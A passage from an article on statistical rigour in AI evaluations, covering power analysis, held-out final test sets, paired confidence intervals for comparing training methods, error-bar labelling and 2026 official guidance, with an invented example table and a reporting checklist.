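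In Miller's own example, where scores vary more, a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. A team that can't add questions can sometimes collect more responses to each one. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten responses per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Authors who use an existing benchmark can't choose its size, but they can do the calculation in reverse and report the smallest gap the benchmark could reliably detect. If that gap is 5 points and previous methods have improved on one another by about 1, the benchmark is unlikely to show whether a new method is better, and it takes less compute to find that out before training anything.

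### Separate the development runs and keep a record

Researchers have to experiment, which is harmless if they do it on items they won't use for the final result. The International Network describes reusing the same items for both as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation (adjusting prompts and settings to find out what a model can do). As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap.

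Those proportions would not suit the invented experiment. They would leave only 140 to 210 of its 700 items for the final test, enough to detect a gap of 5 or 6 points if the methods disagree on 7% of items. A final test with 600 items would require 2,000 to 3,000 items in total. The International Network says, though, that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. A team comparing two training methods should probably first decide how many items the final test needs, then tune on the rest.

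The team should also keep a record of every run, including the ones it abandoned. The International Network recommends that evaluators tag each log as a debugging, development or final run, and record the model version, provider, code version and all the settings. The provider matters because different companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, which can change its scores. Even with the temperature set to zero, a model's responses aren't fully repeatable.

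In the paper, a couple of sentences may be enough: "We trained four versions of A and two of B during development and chose the settings on separate items. The final test used one run of each." Readers can then see that A had more attempts, which may partly explain its lead.

### The invented table, rewritten

The first version of the table printed six scores and two averages, and set A's average of 79.7 in bold. The new version adds the number of items that only one method got right, the paired difference, and its interval:

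| Dataset | Items | A | B | Only A right | Only B right | A − B (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered safely | 200 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 10 | 4 | +3.0 | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| Truthfulness questions answered correctly | 400 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 30 | 36 | −1.5 | −5.5 to 2.5 |
| Harmless requests not refused | 100 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 7 | 4 | +3.0 | −3.5 to 9.5 |
| Mean of the three datasets | 700 | 79.7 | 78.2 | | | +1.5 | −1.3 to 4.3 |

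The intervals use the paired formula from the earlier section, dividing by n. Bowyer and colleagues warn that such intervals tend to be too narrow for small tests, so the interval in the 100-item row may be too narrow. Bonett and Price's adjustment widens it slightly, to between −4.0 and 9.8.

The interval for the mean is about a third narrower than the unpaired one, which ran from −2.9 to 5.9. But it still includes zero, and so do the other three, so the table has no bold type. Here is a sentence that these results do support:

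> On these 700 items, the model trained with A scored 1.5 points higher on average than the model trained with B (95% confidence interval over items: −1.3 to 4.3). We trained one model per method, so the interval does not cover variation between training runs.

These results don't show that A outperforms B. They also don't show that A and B perform equally well, because the interval includes a 4-point lead for A. If the authors had decided in advance that a loss of up to 2 points would be acceptable, perhaps because A is cheaper, they could add that A's model met this standard on average. They couldn't say the same about truthfulness, where A's model might be as much as 5.5 points worse.

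Miller's version of such a table gives the correlation between the two models' scores instead of the counts. The correlation works for any kind of score, but the counts are more useful for yes-or-no results because readers can use them to recalculate the interval or run a different test.

### What error bars have to state

Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) finds that when AI companies put error bars on their charts at all, the bars usually extend one standard error in each direction. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to read it as the range that almost certainly contains the value.

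Suppose two systems score 70% and 75%, each with a standard error of 2 points. Error bars of one standard error would run from 68 to 72 and from 73 to 77, so they would not overlap. But if the systems were tested on independent sets of items, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −0.5 to 10.5 points, and the p-value would be about 0.08.

Arawjo recommends 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide as standard-error bars. Readers who wait for a gap between two of these intervals will still miss some real differences, because the p-value is already about 0.006 when two independent 95% bars just touch. If both systems answered the same items, neither kind of bar shows how certain the difference is. Williams makes the same criticism of the NeurIPS checklist, whose guidance is mainly about error bars on each method. If the main claim is a comparison, the clearest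 chart shows the paired difference and its interval next to a line at zero.

Many error bars aren't clearly labeled. Arawjo mentions a Scale AI leaderboard that calls them only a "range", and an Anthropic caption that reads "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't make clear whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. The wording suggests that they reflect variation between repeated attempts at the same problems and not variation from the choice of problems, but readers can't be sure. METR's chart of time horizons was the only one Arawjo came across that used 95% intervals.

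A caption should state what the error bars show, which source of variation they cover, how many independent units they are based on, and how the authors calculated them. These details fit in one sentence, such as "Bars show 95% Wilson intervals over 200 independent requests, with one training run per method."

Arawjo also wants to replace hard-edged bars, because people tend to treat values just inside and just outside them as completely different. The post describes experiments by Correll and Gleicher in which viewers drew more accurate conclusions from bars that fade gradually. In Arawjo's adaptation, the 95% interval is solid, and the colour fades to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval. Fading bars are a nice idea, but a clear label would fix more of the current problems.

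### When only one training run is affordable

Many teams can afford to train only one model per method. Thomas Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for this situation in 1998, as Williams notes, and it's still a reasonable choice. But the test compares the two trained models, so the conclusion has to be about those models rather than the methods used to train them.

The team can still account for variation between training runs by using an estimate from earlier experiments. In the rewritten table, the average lead of 1.5 points has a standard error of 1.4 over items. If those experiments suggest that such a gap has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the combined standard error is √(1.4² + 2²) = 2.4, and the interval widens to about −3.3 to 6.3. This result depends heavily on the 2-point estimate, so the team should say where it came from.

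If researchers have no existing estimate of the variation between runs, they can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. For a lead of 11 points with a standard error of 1.5 over items, the interval would include zero only if the gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than about 5.4 points. None of the repeated training comparisons described earlier varied nearly that much, so a single run may be enough. For a lead of 3.5 points with the same standard error, a standard deviation of about 1 point would put the result in doubt.

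The team could also repeat the experiment several times on a much smaller model. This would show roughly how variable the method is, although a larger model may vary more or less.

### Official guidance in 2026

The US standards agency, NIST, published two relevant documents early in the year. One of them, NIST AI 800-3 by Keller and colleagues, covers statistics. It asks evaluators to define their measure of accuracy and disclose their assumptions. It also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, a type of the hierarchical models described earlier. On data from 22 language models, the mixed models gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals, but they depend on more assumptions.

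The other document, NIST AI 800-2, covers the whole process of running an automated benchmark. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary practices in three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first draft until March 31, 2026, and the International Network was still linking to that draft in July.

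The International Network's own document has the widest official backing, since the Network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The document recommends a power analysis where possible, several trials per item, and a check of any automated judge against human judgments on a representative sample. It also asks evaluators to report uncertainty, but it gives no formulas and covers this in one sentence, in a list of common problems under "Debug the evaluation".

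The document's scope is a bigger limitation for alignment researchers. It mainly covers what models can do, and it excludes red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. That rules out most of the experiments discussed here. Much of the advice on planning and record-keeping still applies to them, but the document doesn't cover how to count attack attempts or how to report a failure too rare to observe.

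The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more demanding in one respect. According to the International Network, its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

### A short checklist

1. State the claim, and say whether it's about the trained models or the training methods.
2. Define the main comparison before the final test, and label everything else exploratory.
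3. Report the smallest difference that the test could detect with 80% power.
4. Keep the final items out of development, and say how many runs and settings each method had.
5. Print the number of independent items, the paired difference and its interval. For yes-or-no scores, add the number of items that only one method got right.
6. Say what every error bar shows and which source of variation it covers.
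7. Check the judge against human labels on each system's responses.
8. Give the number of training runs, even if it's one.
9. For a demonstration, report the number of attempts and the results of a control.
10. Publish the item-level scores, or explain why you can't.
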